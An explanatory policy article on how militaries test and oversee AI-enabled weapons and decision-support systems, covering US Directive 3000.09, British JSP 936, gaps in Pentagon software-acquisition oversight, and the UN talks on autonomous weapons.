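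In September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo that limits repeat reviews of equipment for stopping drones, such as the depot system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless "a material change creates new risk". They must also reuse one another's test results, and officials will grant interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. The department issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, according to Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

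The memo reasonably tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, because a depot has no defence against drones while it waits for approval. But a reviewer who suspects that retraining has created a new risk may need a new test to prove it. The department could avoid this problem by treating any retraining of the model that labels targets as a material change. Services can also safely reuse test results only for the conditions that the first service tested, so a system's clean record in Arizona is weak evidence that it will be safe in Norway.

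### Why open-ended language models are harder to test

A general language model on a staff officer's computer has no natural set of operating conditions to test, because nobody can list in advance what people will ask it. Its answer can change with small differences in wording or with what came earlier in the conversation. Many systems also choose words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

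Some answers are also harder to mark than others. In the drone test, everyone knows which drones were friendly, but someone has to judge whether a summary of 40 reports left out anything important, and judges make mistakes. If they wrongly fail 2% of good answers, a perfect model would appear to fail about six times in 300. The test then can't confirm a failure rate below 1% unless someone rechecks every reported failure. Judges may also pass bad answers, which makes the model appear to fail less often than it does, and rechecking only the reported failures won't correct this.

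An army can still test a language model for particular jobs. It could approve one for summarising supply reports after testing it on several hundred of them, and require a separate test before anyone uses it to draft the legal case for a strike. The army would also need a way to stop people from using the model for jobs it hasn't been approved for, since they can type either request into the same chat window.

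### The US directive on weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment in advance, when deciding where, when and against what to switch the weapon on, so a person doesn't have to approve every target.

The directive never defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision a missed opportunity because it kept this wording from the 2012 version. The flexibility has a purpose, since a crew with 20 seconds to stop a missile can't follow the same procedure as a staff with two days to study a building. But a tester can't pass or fail a design based on this wording alone.

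Other, more concrete provisions require the interface to distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or prompt for more input.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one that engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so a weapon sent to find and attack any T-72 is autonomous.

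Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. Several kinds are exempt, including weapons that defend an occupied base against sudden or massed attacks, if they attack only objects and an operator supervises them. The depot system was originally semi-autonomous because an operator approves each launch. If the army changes the setting so that the interceptor launches unless the operator objects within 15 seconds, the system becomes an autonomous weapon. It could still be exempt from senior review because it defends a staffed depot against drones, but the design and testing requirements would still apply.

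The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the process without imposing major new limits.

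The 2023 wording may not last. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

Congress may put the central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law, which would stop a future secretary from deleting it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require such judgment and systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

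### Rules that also cover decision support

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it generally wouldn't cover software that ranks targets on a staff officer's screen, even if people act on the ranking within minutes. The Pentagon's broader AI principles cover such software but are much less specific.

Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence. It puts into practice a set of ethical principles. One requires that humans be clearly responsible for AI-enabled systems and have defined ways to control them throughout each system's life. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean real-time supervision or limits people set beforehand, so the phrase is about as flexible as the American one.

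The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, also covers decision support. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding. It asks states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and can't do and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

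| Rule | Covers decision support? | What it requires of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, only weapons | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| Pentagon AI principles | Yes | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", while remaining responsible |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Clear responsibility and defined means of human control |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Training to understand the system and reduce automation bias |

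The declaration addresses a real problem but sets no standard for success, so a state could give every operator a one-hour lecture on automation bias and claim to have complied.

Allies may also apply different standards to the same operation. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, there are three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. In a combined headquarters, one partner's officers might be allowed to act on a recommendation that another partner's officers must first review.

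Britain also faces pressure for speed. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (January 2025) urged the Ministry of Defence to become more comfortable with risk and rapid development cycles. The committee left questions about lethal force to an earlier House of Lords inquiry. Shorter cycles can let developers fix faults sooner, but they also produce more versions to retest.

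### Human oversight in Pentagon software buying

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether such principles reach the offices that buy software. They studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software-intensive systems. They imagined a programme called Targeting AI, which would combine images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a person. They then traced both this programme and conventional flight-planning software through the planning documents and decisions that the pathway requires.

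They rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent:

| Subject | Rating for Targeting AI | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Explicit | Supplementary guidance covers the operating envelope and variable performance |
| Data | Partial | No minimum standards for the origin, labelling or versions of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
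| Maintenance | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required oversight document or review gate |

The Pentagon has plenty of guidance on human oversight, including its AI principles and a strategy for applying them. But the pathway doesn't require an oversight plan, and no standard review before development begins checks whether people will be able to supervise or override the system. A careful office can add both, but one in a hurry can skip them and still complete all the required paperwork.

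The good rating for testing depends on offices using the supplementary documents, which contain the most useful AI guidance. An office that overlooks them might test a targeting model like ordinary software, such as a route planner, whose output is either right or wrong. The maintenance gap could also lead an office to treat retraining as a routine software update.

The study analysed documents, so it doesn't show how often real programmes neglect oversight. A single analyst assigned the ratings, and another might have chosen "explicit" or "absent" for some of them. The central finding is easier to check because it depends on whether a required document exists. It also fits the limits of Directive 3000.09, which requires the kind of review gate that Lugo and Davis found missing, but only for certain autonomous weapons. Even if the Pentagon treated Targeting AI as part of a semi-autonomous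 weapon, the directive's senior review wouldn't apply.

Lugo and Davis propose a branch of the pathway for AI, with required content on data, retraining and oversight. The oversight section could specify the envelope, the results of joint tests with operators, and who has authority to suspend the system. A reviewer could then check evidence instead of relying on a promise that a human will remain in the loop.

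Later reforms have mostly addressed other problems. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires human review when AI writes or changes safety-critical code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction also requires records of the models and significant datasets that developers use to generate or test software. These rules cover how programmers use AI, but not how an officer supervises a targeting model.

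Later that month, Hegseth ordered work on a new way to buy autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the new process will connect operators with developers and emphasise rapid testing and fielding. Closer contact between the two could improve joint testing if the office in charge makes time for it.

Congress may have created a better opportunity to close the oversight gap. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, along with guidelines for buying future ones. That framework could help, but only if it covers operators as well as models. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for stronger protections in the 2027 bill.

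### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International talks have focused on lethal autonomous weapons, so even a successful treaty might not cover decision-support systems such as Maven. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, its review conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

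The decision goes beyond discussion but does not give a mandate to negotiate a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The decision creates no duties for armed forces yet, and states would still have to agree on any binding rule about automation bias.

About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported that advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction at the conference. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an "instrument", a term that could cover both binding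 and non-binding agreements.

States that resist a treaty generally argue that existing law is enough. The law of war already prohibits attacks on civilians and disproportionate harm to them, whatever the weapon. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the US delegation said that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law requires and promote responsible behaviour. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* also described Russia as traditionally unwilling to commit itself in advance. Both countries have large arms industries, which gives them a further reason to avoid limits.

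Supporters of a treaty answer that general duties don't specify how much control a person must keep over a machine that chooses its own targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would be easier to apply when it is clear from a weapon's design what it is meant to detect. A ban on unpredictable weapons would need agreed tests, because a weapon can be predictable only under certain conditions. Without such details, a treaty could be as vague as a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

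The consensus rule makes a strict treaty unlikely in this forum. The 2021 conference ended with a weak mandate after a few military powers blocked negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) recommended a separate process like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. States that want binding limits could then agree on them without a Russian or American veto. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the leading developers of autonomous weapons would probably stay out.
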